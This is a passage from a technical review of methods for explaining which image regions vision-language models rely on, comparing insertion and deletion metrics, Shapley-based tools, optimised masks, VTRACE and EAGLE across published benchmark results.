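| Score and ranking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
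| Deletion, A C B D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Insertion, A C B D | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The deletion score is worse for the map that missed the second label, while the insertion score is the same for both maps. For the graph, the model needs both regions, so removing either one ruins the answer, and only the insertion score shows that a map ranked the key too low. A paper that reports just one of these scores can therefore miss one of these errors.

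On ImageNet photographs, RISE did better on both scores than a sliding grey window or LIME, which estimates each patch's importance from random combinations of patches.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

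The comparison was unequal because RISE had about 18 times as many forward passes on ResNet-50 as the sliding window. The window was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time over photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 441 positions. The paper also reports only one window size, and a smaller window might have done better.

A bigger problem is that both scores are also computed by hiding pixels, so the choice of fill can distort them too. On the bar chart with black bars, black squares made the paper above bar A look important. A deletion test that blacks out the top-ranked pixels would wrongly confirm this and give the map a good score, because blacking out that paper makes bar A look taller. Testing a black-square map with a different fill is a simple precaution.

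Petsiuk and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They warn that a classifier might mistake an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain background for a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Much of each curve still comes from images with large parts missing, where missingness bias is worst.

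Researchers still use insertion and deletion scores for vision-language models. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, tested methods of ranking visual tokens on Qwen3-VL-8B and tracked the likelihood of the model's whole response. When they removed or restored only visual tokens, their method averaged about 0.64 for insertion and 0.34 for deletion across six benchmarks.

If both tests use the same fill, a random ranking scores the same on insertion and deletion, on average, so the gap between the two scores helps show whether a ranking is better than chance. Gu and colleagues report that LLaVA-CAM, which makes its maps from a model's internals, scored 0.765 for insertion and 0.774 for deletion with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on yes-or-no questions about objects. Because these scores are nearly equal, the ranking was probably no better than chance, even though the insertion score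 is fairly high. Greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that helps most, scored 0.931 for insertion and 0.371 for deletion.

### Shapley values for many regions

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, RISE and methods based on Shapley values, by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to measure, and how to summarise the results. Occlusion and RISE both set pixels to zero and measure the prediction, but they summarise the results differently. Occlusion removes one region at a time, while RISE averages the prediction over the masks that leave a given region visible.

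For $n$ regions, Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, define the Shapley value of region $i$ as

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{P}\big(r(P_i \cup \{i\}) - r(P_i)\big)$$

The sum runs over every possible order $P$ of the regions, $P_i$ is the set that comes before region $i$ in that order, and $r$ is the model's score when only the given regions are visible. No other rule for dividing the score has all four of these properties:

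- The values add up to the total that the regions produce together.
- Two regions that contribute equally get equal values.
- A region that never changes the score gets zero.
- If the score is a sum of two scores, each region's value is the sum of its values for the two.

On a log-probability scale, the Shapley values for an answer sum to the difference between its score with the full image and its score with the image completely hidden. If the model would give its answer a probability of 0.70 from the text alone and 0.95 with the image, the values across the whole map sum to only 0.31. A faint Shapley map may therefore mean that the model hardly needed the image.

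Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for more than a couple of dozen regions. With 242 squares, there are about $7 \times 10^{72}$ combinations of visible and hidden squares. Researchers usually sample random orders instead. For each order, they start with a fully hidden image, reveal the squares one by one and run the model after each step. This takes about 242 passes per order. The credits in each order add up to the correct total, even if only a few orders are sampled.

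Individual values take more orders to estimate precisely. Each beaker label gets either 0 or 1.34 in a given order, so after 100 orders, or about 24,000 model runs, its estimate still has a standard error of about 0.07. The squares also can't overlap, because hiding one would then hide part of another, so Shapley maps can't use the fine steps of the chemistry map. On average, the pictures in this procedure have half of their squares hidden.

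### PixelSHAP and whole objects

Hiding objects instead of squares makes the number of regions manageable. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses one model, Grounding DINO, to detect the objects in a photograph and another, SAM, to trace their outlines. Its method, PixelSHAP, then hides different objects, asks the vision-language model the same question each time, and compares each new response with the original using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The more an object's absence changes the response, the higher the object scores.

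PixelSHAP therefore needs no log-probabilities and works with commercial services that return only text. However, it misses any loss of confidence that leaves the response unchanged. It also suits descriptions of street scenes better than multiple-choice exams, where "The answer is B" and "The answer is C" may have very similar embeddings although one of them is wrong.

Goldshmidt compared three ways to hide an object. Masking the exact outline leaves a silhouette that the model may recognise. Masking a rectangular box removes the silhouette but often covers neighbouring objects. The third method masks the box but leaves any neighbouring objects inside it visible, and usually worked best. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, PixelSHAP ranked the right object first in 67.5 per cent of cases with this method, 59.6 per cent with outlines and 58.1 per cent with plain boxes.

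Goldshmidt used GPT-4o to determine the "right object". Given photographs with labelled objects, GPT-4o wrote a question about each photograph and named the object needed to answer it. The table compares the results for the third way of hiding objects with those for two rules that ignore the model.

| Model or rule | Right object first (%) | Right object in top three (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
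| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 87.7 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5 | 89.2 | 28 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.8 | 83.3 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 52.7 | 86.7 | 74 |
| Pick the most central object | 37.5 | 75.9 | 0 |
| Pick the largest object | 22.7 | 61.1 | 0 |

PixelSHAP clearly beats both rules at ranking the right object first. Its lead is smaller for the top three, because picking central objects already succeeds three times in four. Goldshmidt may be right that the better results for the commercial models are a sign that they attend more precisely to relevant objects, but the test measures plausibility. If PixelSHAP correctly showed that a model had based its answer on the background, that result would count as an error.

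PixelSHAP may also overlook objects that show the same information, a failure that Shapley values are supposed to fix. It takes its sampling method from *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), a similar tool for text prompts. This method runs the model once without each item, adds some random combinations, and subtracts the average similarity without an item from the average with it. Goldshmidt reports that PixelSHAP needs only slightly more runs than there are objects, so nearly all runs hide a single object. If a photograph showed the answer on two signs, hiding either one alone would leave the response unchanged, and neither sign would score above an irrelevant object.

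Goldshmidt defends the shortcut by saying that hiding one object at a time already has a 92 per cent correlation with exact Shapley values. The figure comes from TokenSHAP, which used cosine similarity to compare estimated and exact values for words in text prompts. It is weak evidence about photographs with redundant objects, and an average can be high even when the estimates are wrong in unusual cases.

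The result also depends on the segmenter, the software that finds and outlines the objects. Goldshmidt calls this a configuration choice rather than a limitation, since users can plug in a segmenter made for their field. That's reasonable for traffic scenes or medical scans. But an object the segmenter misses can't get a score, and the segmenter may outline a titration curve as one object, in which case PixelSHAP couldn't show that the steep part mattered and the flat part didn't. A plain grid is cruder, but it doesn't require deciding in advance what counts as an object.

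### How much the image matters against the text

Shapley values can also measure how much of an answer depends on the image and how much on the words. The text-only tests in the chemistry study measured this by lost accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object that accuracy misses cases where a model uses the image and still gets the answer wrong. Removing the image can't lower accuracy in those cases, because the answer was already wrong.

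MM-SHAP computes a Shapley value for each text token and image patch with respect to the model's prediction. It then sums the absolute values and reports the text's share of the total. It hides patches by making them black. For $p$ tokens and patches in total, it samples $2p+1$ combinations, so a typical caption and image with 40 tokens and patches take 81 runs.

The 2022 study tested early models, which mostly matched pictures with captions. On a benchmark of subtly wrong captions, the text's average share was 42 per cent for LXMERT, 51 per cent for CLIP, and between 56 and 62 per cent for four versions of ALBEF. Models that write their answers depend much more on text. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) tested four models with 7 billion parameters each on 100 questions per dataset. On questions about photographs, the text's share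 ranged from 85 per cent for mPLUG-Owl3 to 97 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral.

The text includes the question, without which no model would know what to answer, so a text share of 97 per cent doesn't mean that the image contributes 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. The share also depends on how finely the researcher divides each input. Pollard and Wray found that VideoLLaMA3 seemed to depend strongly on the video as a whole, although each frame contributed very little compared with a word. The model took in up to 180 frames, and many small values can add up to a large share. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by matching the number of patches to the length of the text, usually 36 patches in the 2024 study.

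Sampling errors add up in the same way. An irrelevant patch should get zero, but its estimate will be slightly above or below, and ignoring the sign counts either error as a contribution. Averaging over a dataset removes the random scatter but not this upward bias, although Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the errors average out. The bias probably pulls the text and image shares towards 50 per cent when there are about as many patches as words. If so, the models that write answers may depend on text even more than their measured shares indicate.

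Treating the whole image as one player and the whole text as another avoids both problems. Yuan and colleagues do this to put image and text scores on a common scale. If $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ are the drops in log-probability from hiding the image, the text, or both, the image's Shapley value is

$$\varphi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

Suppose the drops are 1.0 without the image, 2.0 without the text and 2.4 without either. The image's Shapley value is then 0.7 and the text's is 1.7, so the image's share is 29 per cent. The calculation takes four forward passes and no sampling. If a question is equally impossible to answer without the image or without the text, each gets a share of half, which is a more sensible benchmark for the image than 100 per cent.

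The most useful result from MM-SHAP is that the image mattered more when the four models explained their answers than when they gave them. The text's share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations than for answers, and the difference was larger for chain of thought than for explanations written afterwards.

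## Maps for answers of many words

Outside multiple-choice exams, vision-language models mostly answer in sentences, so researchers can't simply track the log-probability of a single letter. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaVA-1.5 answering a question about a painting with "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." Most of that sentence would be nearly as probable without the image. "Was" and "by" follow from the grammar, and once the model has written "Leon", it can complete the name without the image. A map of the whole sentence's log-probability therefore mixes the few tokens that depend on the image with many that mostly add noise.

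An early solution was to make one map per word. In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) asked whether a captioning model produced "woman" because it had recognised a woman or because "A woman" is a likely way to start a caption. Their method is the reverse of occlusion. They divided the image's features into 64 regions, kept only one region at a time, and recorded the probability of each word in the caption.

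In a video that the model described as "a woman is skating on the snow", the word "skating" depended mainly on the snow and very little on the skier, which could explain why the model mistook skiing for skating. But the maps for "a" and "is" also seemed to highlight particular regions. Ramanishka and colleagues attributed this to scaling, since they had stretched each map to run from 0 to 1, which made tiny differences look as strong as large ones. The scaling also makes their question about "woman" hard to answer, because the stretched map has a bright spot somewhere even if the word is probable whichever region the model sees.

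### Choosing the tokens to explain

Xing and colleagues avoid this problem by first measuring how much each token depends on the image. They run the model on the original image $I$ and on a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$, with the same question and the same answer text. For token $a_t$ of the answer, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\text{LLR}_t = \ln P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I) - \ln P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde I)$$

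Here $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $a_t$. Each token's log-ratio is the drop in its log-probability when an occluder covers the whole image. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratios add up to the drop for the whole answer. The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Xing and colleagues describe for the painting.

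| Part of the answer | Probability with image | Probability with blur | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| the painting was created by | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Leon | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| ardo da Vinci | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Whole answer | | | 4.75 |

The method keeps the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold, except the first token, which it always leaves out. The score to explain is the sum of the kept tokens' log-probabilities. With a threshold of 1, only "Leon" would remain. The first token often determines the structure of the sentence, so "Yes" may become less likely only because the model would now start with "The image". When the painting was blurred, LLaVA-1.5 did start that way, and it named Vincent van Gogh as the artist.

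Leaving out the first token is sensible when the answer is a sentence but wrong when the answer is short. If the reply is just "B" or "No", the first token is the answer, and leaving it out would leave nothing to explain.

The same selection would work with a sliding square. Because the answer text is fixed, one forward pass gives the log-probability of every token in it. The 904 passes for an average local chemistry image could therefore produce a separate map for each token of a long answer, and the ratios would show which maps are worth looking at. A map for "Vinci" would be almost blank even if the model had recognised the painting, because the earlier tokens already make "Vinci" easy to predict.

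### A mask in place of a square

Instead of a sliding square, Xing and colleagues use an optimised mask, a method they adapted from *iGOS++* (2020), which explains image classifiers. The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel sharp and 0 replaces it with its blurred version:

$$I_M = I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1-M)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If $f$ is the score of the selected tokens, the software looks for the mask that minimises

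$$f(I_M) - f(I_{1-M}) + g(M)$$

The first term rewards a mask if blurring its region ruins the answer, and the second rewards it if keeping only that region sharp preserves the answer. The penalty $g$ keeps the blurred region small and smooth. The software starts with a rough mask, calculates how a small change in each mask value would affect the total, adjusts all the values slightly, and repeats.

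The beaker and graph from the discussion of Shapley values show why it helps to have both terms. With only the first term, the mask for the graph could cover just the key, because blurring the key is enough to make the model fail. With only the second, the mask for the beaker could cover just one label. With both terms, including each label on the beaker and each necessary part of the graph improves the total by 1.34, so each mask covers both regions unless the penalty for a larger mask outweighs the improvement.

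The optimised mask has an advantage here because a sliding square would miss both beaker labels. It can also follow an object's outline. But its values are harder to interpret. On an occlusion map, 0.266 is a measured drop in log-probability at that position, whereas on a mask it is only how sharp the pixel was when the optimisation stopped. The method also finds only supportive regions, so it has no equivalent of the blue patches.

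The software also needs gradients, which requires access to the model's weights and a version of the image processing that gradients can pass through. For LLaVA-OneVision, Xing and colleagues had to rewrite the step that cuts an image into crops. For Cambrian, which has several vision encoders, they applied one mask to the image before passing it to the encoders.

Optimisation can also find masks that exploit quirks of the network. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective on *iGOS++* and its predecessor I-GOS, describes masks that lowered a classifier's score by breaking up important features without fully covering them. Such masks score well on deletion but badly on insertion. Adding an insertion term to the objective raised the insertion score from 59 to 72 per cent for masks of 28 by 28 values. The finer masks also showed that one classifier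 sometimes diagnosed COVID-19 from a printed character in the corner of a chest X-ray.

### How well the masks score

Xing and colleagues compared their masks with Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, and with T-MM and IIA, two methods that can explain transformers. They used three benchmarks of questions about images (MMVP, MMStar and CV-Bench) and one of open-ended questions, LLaVA-Bench. The scores are scaled so that the original image gives 1 and the blurred image gives 0. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

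| Model | Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Grad-CAM | 0.676 | 0.445 |
| | T-MM | 0.831 | 0.385 |
| | IIA | 0.391 | 0.846 |
| | Optimised mask | 0.355 | 0.898 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Grad-CAM | 0.381 | 0.541 |
| | T-MM | 0.572 | 0.624 |
| | IIA | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| | Optimised mask | 0.305 | 0.844 |
| Cambrian-8B | Grad-CAM | 0.433 | 0.588 |
| | Optimised mask | 0.355 | 0.788 |

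The optimised mask had the best scores for every model on every benchmark, but according to the retrospective, these masks were designed to optimise deletion and insertion, the same metrics used to score them here. That advantage could explain the mask's small lead over IIA on LLaVA-1.5. It is harder to explain the results on LLaVA-OneVision this way, because IIA's deletion score there was above its insertion score, slightly worse than a random ranking would do. Xing and colleagues didn't include a sliding square in the comparison, so the table doesn't show whether the added complexity improves on plain occlusion.

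They also tested three fills on LLaVA-1.5, which gives a rare comparison of fills on a vision-language model.

| Fill | MMVP deletion | MMVP insertion | MMStar insertion | CV-Bench insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| Blank (all zeros) | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Random noise | 0.381 | 0.696 | 0.838 | 0.884 |

Blur gave much better insertion scores than noise on all three benchmarks, though noise gave slightly better deletion scores on CV-Bench. One likely reason is that insertion starts with almost the whole image hidden, and blur preserves the broad colours and layout, which may help the model interpret the first regions restored. The result supports using blur for masks that hide large areas, but is less informative about masking a single square on a line drawing.

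Choosing which answer tokens to score mattered less than choosing what to fill the hidden regions with. Using the probability of the whole sentence instead of the chosen tokens lowered the insertion score from 0.811 to 0.784 on MMVP and from 0.953 to 0.906 on MMStar, and made almost no difference on CV-Bench. Many of these answers are short, and choosing tokens would probably help more with long descriptions.

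The original *iGOS++* method optimises separate masks for deletion and insertion, then multiplies them. This improved insertion scores by about 0.01 but took an average of 19.1 seconds per example, compared with 7.4 for a single mask, so the single mask is a reasonable choice. The settings need care. Making the penalty term meant to steady the early steps ten times stronger worsened deletion on MMVP from 0.366 to 0.514 and insertion from 0.811 to 0.705. Optimisation can also get stuck on a poor solution, which can't happen with a sliding square, although that method has settings too.

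### Right answers and sensible regions

After generating the masks, Xing and colleagues checked a random 100 examples for whether the answer was correct and whether the highlighted region was one a person would expect. Often only one of the two was true. All the models tended to answer questions about the overall scene correctly, with sensible regions. They often got spatial and reasoning questions wrong even when the mask highlighted the right place. Cambrian did well at counting but often relied on regions that made little sense to people.

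The hundred examples cover five types of question, which leaves about 20 per type, and the judgements are subjective. The failures on spatial questions are still believable, because finding two objects is only the first step in deciding which is on the left. The odd regions behind Cambrian's correct counts are harder to interpret. The model may count in an unexpected way or guess common numbers, or the mask may have settled in the wrong place.

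Xing and colleagues also report that the choice of vision encoder significantly affected the focus regions (p = 0.0008), while the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121). LLaVA-OneVision's insertion score was 0.792 with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.754 with 72 billion. However, maps with similar scores may highlight different places, and a p-value of 0.121 from a handful of models is weak evidence that size has no effect.

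### Answers that do not need the image

All these maps come from questions that passed a filter, which is arguably the most useful part of the study. Before making any maps, Xing and colleagues blurred the whole image and measured how far the probability of each answer fell. The table gives the percentage of questions on which it fell by less than 30 per cent, or less than 0.36 in log-probability.

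| Model | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.3 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 16.3 | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| Cambrian | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

For a quarter of the MMVP questions, then, LLaVA-1.5 would have been nearly as likely to give its answer without a clear image. These answers come largely from the language prior, which is what the model would say from the text alone. Hiding parts of the image barely lowers their probability, so the penalty determines the shape of the optimised mask, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail in such cases. Sliding a square over the image would produce only small drops, mostly from noise and the fill, but an automatic colour scale would still show the largest in bright red.

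They kept only the questions on which every model's answer clearly depended on the image, which were 35 per cent of MMVP, 47 per cent of MMStar and 34 per cent of CV-Bench. The cut-off must have been high, because a cut-off at 70 per cent would have kept at least 62.5 per cent of the MMStar questions. The three models' shares of MMStar questions with a fall of less than 70 per cent add up to only 37.5 per cent. The results about focus regions therefore come from the questions that depend most on the image, and may not hold for the rest.

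The filter has two weaknesses. Long answers pass it more easily because small losses multiply. If each of 20 tokens becomes 5 per cent less likely, the whole answer becomes 64 per cent less likely. Also, a blurred photograph can still show whether it is night or whether a wall is blue, so a model that answers such a question from the image may look as if it hadn't used the image. Running the model once more with no image would distinguish these cases from answers that come from language priors.

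Other studies have also found many questions that models can answer from the text alone. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7 per cent on AI2D, a set of diagram questions, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Some of these questions remain even after careful filtering. MMStar was filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the image, but *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that a group of three models was exactly as accurate without the image on 303 of its 1,500 questions. That count would also include questions the models got wrong both with and without the image.

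*MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and reports ratios of 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks. The ratio needs careful interpretation because it includes correct guesses. On the local chemistry exam, it would be 81 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 59 per cent for o4-mini, although o4-mini answered more questions correctly without the images. GPT-4.1-mini's ratio is higher mainly because its accuracy with images was much lower than o4-mini's.

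Some newer benchmarks do need the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. It passed 67 at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times, about as many as lucky guesses on two-way questions would produce. Whether a model can answer without the image therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, so a researcher has to check each question. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) does something similar by excluding questions that a model answers correctly without the image and measuring how much the image changes the log-odds.

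### When most of the image is hidden

Accuracy can also stay high when a model does use the image. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered random blocks of the images in four benchmarks and tested five models. Accuracy fell only marginally, even with 75 per cent of the image covered. They conclude that the models often rely on the wording of the question rather than on specific visual features.

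Language priors probably explain part of this, but random blocks also leave a quarter of the image visible in scattered pieces, which may be enough to answer from. *Seeing without Looking* found that deleting 75 per cent of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3 per cent on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. With no image at all, their accuracy dropped to near chance.

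The same study blacked out the object that each question asked about. Qwen3-VL-32B had answered "yes" to 96 per cent of the questions whose object was present. It still answered "yes" to 90 per cent when black pixels covered the object's exact shape, and to 74 per cent when a black box covered the object and its immediate surroundings. The silhouette may reveal the object, and so may the rest of the scene, as a kitchen suggests a fridge. The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shrank even where the answer stayed the same, so a log-probability map would record the change.

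Blur gives a similar result. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the strongest blur lowered accuracy on RePOPE, another set of questions about objects, from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent. But of the answers that stayed the same at every level of blur, 93.3 per cent were correct. For those questions, the models did not need the fine detail that a small square hides, so a nearly blank occlusion map would be faithful.

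### Tracing evidence through written reasoning

Reasoning models generate much longer answers. Yuan and colleagues explain the whole response with a method called VTRACE. The model generates its reasoning and answer once, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and they keep that text fixed. To make the map, they follow contributions from token to token inside the model instead of covering parts of the image.

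First, VTRACE estimates how much each token contributed directly to each later one. It uses the attention weights and the information passed between them, after subtracting the average for all image tokens or all text tokens, so that a patch is credited only for how it differs from the average. VTRACE sets negative contributions to zero, so, like the optimised mask, it does not show suppressive regions.

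Then it adds up the indirect routes. In one of the paper's examples, a police officer's cap influences the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge" in the reasoning. Suppose a patch of the cap contributes 0.02 to the answer directly. It also contributes 0.3 to "wearing", which contributes 0.4 to the answer, and 0.5 to "badge", which contributes 0.3. Multiplying along each route gives 0.12 and 0.15, so the patch's total is 0.29, of which the direct route is a small part. If the matrix $\widehat W$ holds all the direct contributions, scaled so that the largest is 1, the sum over routes of every length is

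$$R = \widehat W + \widehat W^2 + \widehat W^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \widehat W)^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because tokens contribute only to later tokens. In the real example, the cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest route and 2nd by all routes together. The last step uses the two-player Shapley values to put image and text scores on a common scale, without changing the order of the image patches.

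Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. When they ranked only image tokens, VTRACE's insertion score was on average 6.8 per cent higher than that of the best rival on each benchmark, and its deletion score was 9.3 per cent lower. When they ranked image and text tokens together, insertion was 7.1 per cent higher and deletion 18.0 per cent lower. The indirect routes mattered most, since without them insertion fell from 0.631 to 0.578 for images and from 0.610 to 0.470 for image and text together.

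The scoring makes every method look slightly better than it is. Yuan and colleagues don't let an insertion curve fall or a deletion curve rise, so random fluctuations raise the insertion score and lower the deletion score. ReAGent, the weakest rival, averaged 0.51 for insertion and 0.45 for deletion on image tokens, and a random ranking might show a similar gap. VTRACE's gap is much larger, with scores of 0.64 and 0.34.

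Scoring the whole text also measures the image's effect on the reasoning, which a score for only the final letter would miss. But the score averages over every token, including the grammatical ones that Xing and colleagues removed. And because the text is fixed, the score can't show that the model would have reasoned differently without the cap.

VTRACE traces a full response in a median of 0.26 seconds, but it needs access to the model's internals and about 31 gigabytes of memory for 3,000 tokens. Because it infers influence from those internals, its maps should be tested directly. A researcher could cover the ten highest-ranked patches one at a time and rescore the fixed text, which takes 11 forward passes, then have the model write new reasoning for the few patches that matter most.

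## Searching for the smallest set of regions that supports an answer

A researcher can look for a few regions that are enough to produce the answer by themselves. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called EAGLE, which needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, not gradients or attention weights.

### Sufficiency and necessity

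EAGLE first divides the image into about 64 irregular regions, each a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It keeps the model's answer fixed and gives every set of regions $S$ a score:

$$F(S) = p(S) + \big(1 - p(V \setminus S)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of all regions, $p(S)$ is the probability of the answer when only $S$ is visible, and $p(V \setminus S)$ is its probability when only $S$ is hidden. The first term measures sufficiency, or how well $S$ supports the answer alone, and the second measures necessity, or how much less probable the answer becomes without $S$. For answers with several tokens, EAGLE adds up the tokens' scores.

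The search is greedy. It tries every region alone and keeps the one with the highest score, then tries adding each remaining region to it, and continues until it has ranked all the regions.

The beaker with two "hydrogen" labels illustrates this. In the table, the graph needs three parts instead of two: the line, the key and the axis units.

| Regions in the set | Sufficiency | Necessity | Total |
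|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker, neither label | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Beaker, one label | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Beaker, both labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| Graph, no part | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Graph, one part | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Graph, two parts | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Graph, all three parts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.70 |

On the beaker, the search correctly picks both labels first. On the graph, it picks one part and then has no basis for choosing the next, because adding a second part raises the total no more than adding a piece of blank paper does. With real probabilities, a second part will usually help a little, but a greedy search can still miss regions that are useful only together.

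Greedy searches come with a guarantee when the score never falls as the set grows and has diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less when more regions are already in the set. The search then reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score for a set of a given size. Chen and colleagues designed their score with diminishing returns in mind but admit that it may not strictly have them. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that it can't, except in a trivial case. The gain from adding region $e$ first is

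$$\big(p(e) - p(\varnothing)\big) + \big(p(V) - p(V \setminus e)\big)$$

and the gain from adding it last is the same two brackets in the opposite order. If gains can only shrink, one that starts and ends at the same value can never change, so the regions could not interact at all. Greedy search may still work well in practice, but the usual theorem doesn't explain why.

### Thousands of forward passes

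The first step tests 64 sets, the second 63, and so on, for a total of

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} = \frac{64 \times 65}{2} = 2{,}080$$

Each set needs two forward passes, one for each term, so the search takes about 4,160 passes. This agrees with the average of 4,169 that the *PhaseWin* paper reports for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The chemistry map took 904 passes, and its black square had only about a quarter of the area of one region in an average local exam image divided into 64. Dividing that image into 242 regions would increase the search to almost 59,000 passes.

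Fewer regions may be enough for photographs. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues got an insertion score of 0.687 from 36 regions, which require only 666 sets, and 0.701 from 64 regions. The loss would probably be larger for a line drawing, since one region could contain several bonds.

PhaseWin uses fewer passes because it doesn't test every region at every step. It scores all the remaining regions once, adds the best one, and discards any whose gain was much smaller. It then rescores only the most promising candidates, from a window of 16, until their gains become too small, and then repeats the full scan. On captions for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, it achieved nearly the same scores with about a third of the passes.

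| Method, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Forward passes | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| Greedy search | 4,169 | 0.641 | 0.437 |
| PhaseWin | 1,413 | 0.635 | 0.452 |

RISE used more passes than either search and did much worse on both scores.

### How much a word relies on the image

EAGLE also estimates how much each word of the answer depends on the image. The simple approach is to subtract the word's probability without the image from its probability with the full image. Chen and colleagues object that the probability may rise and then fall as regions are added back. A word might have a probability of 0.60 with no image, 0.95 with the ten most helpful regions, and 0.62 with all 64, because some of the other regions lower it. The simple approach gives a difference of 0.02, although the image clearly affects the word.

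EAGLE's measure uses the whole curve. If $S_r$ contains the first $r$ regions in the ranking, the word's reliance on the image is

$$I = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \Big(p(S_r) - \min_{1 \le j \le n} p(S_j)\Big)$$

A word that the image doesn't affect has a flat curve and scores 0. But the minimum leaves out the empty image, so a word can also score 0 when a single region determines it. If the first region raises the probability of "hydrogen" from 0.25 to 0.95 and later regions don't change it, the curve is flat from the first region onwards and the word scores 0. Including the empty image in the minimum would fix this.

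The algorithm in the supplement to *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* uses a different formula, which subtracts each probability from the maximum. If a word's probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 at the second of 64 regions, the first formula gives 44.1 and the second gives 0.7. If the jump comes at the last region, the values are swapped. Anyone who uses this measure should check which version the code computes.

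### Results on captions and questions

Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM and with the version of iGOS++ that Xing and colleagues adapted for vision-language models. The table gives the results for COCO captions, including the time per example.

| Model | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 15 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 36 |
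| | EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 258 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 22 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 63 |
| | EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 436 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.612 | 0.624 | 54 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.627 | 0.573 | 40 |
| | EAGLE | 0.767 | 0.465 | 804 |

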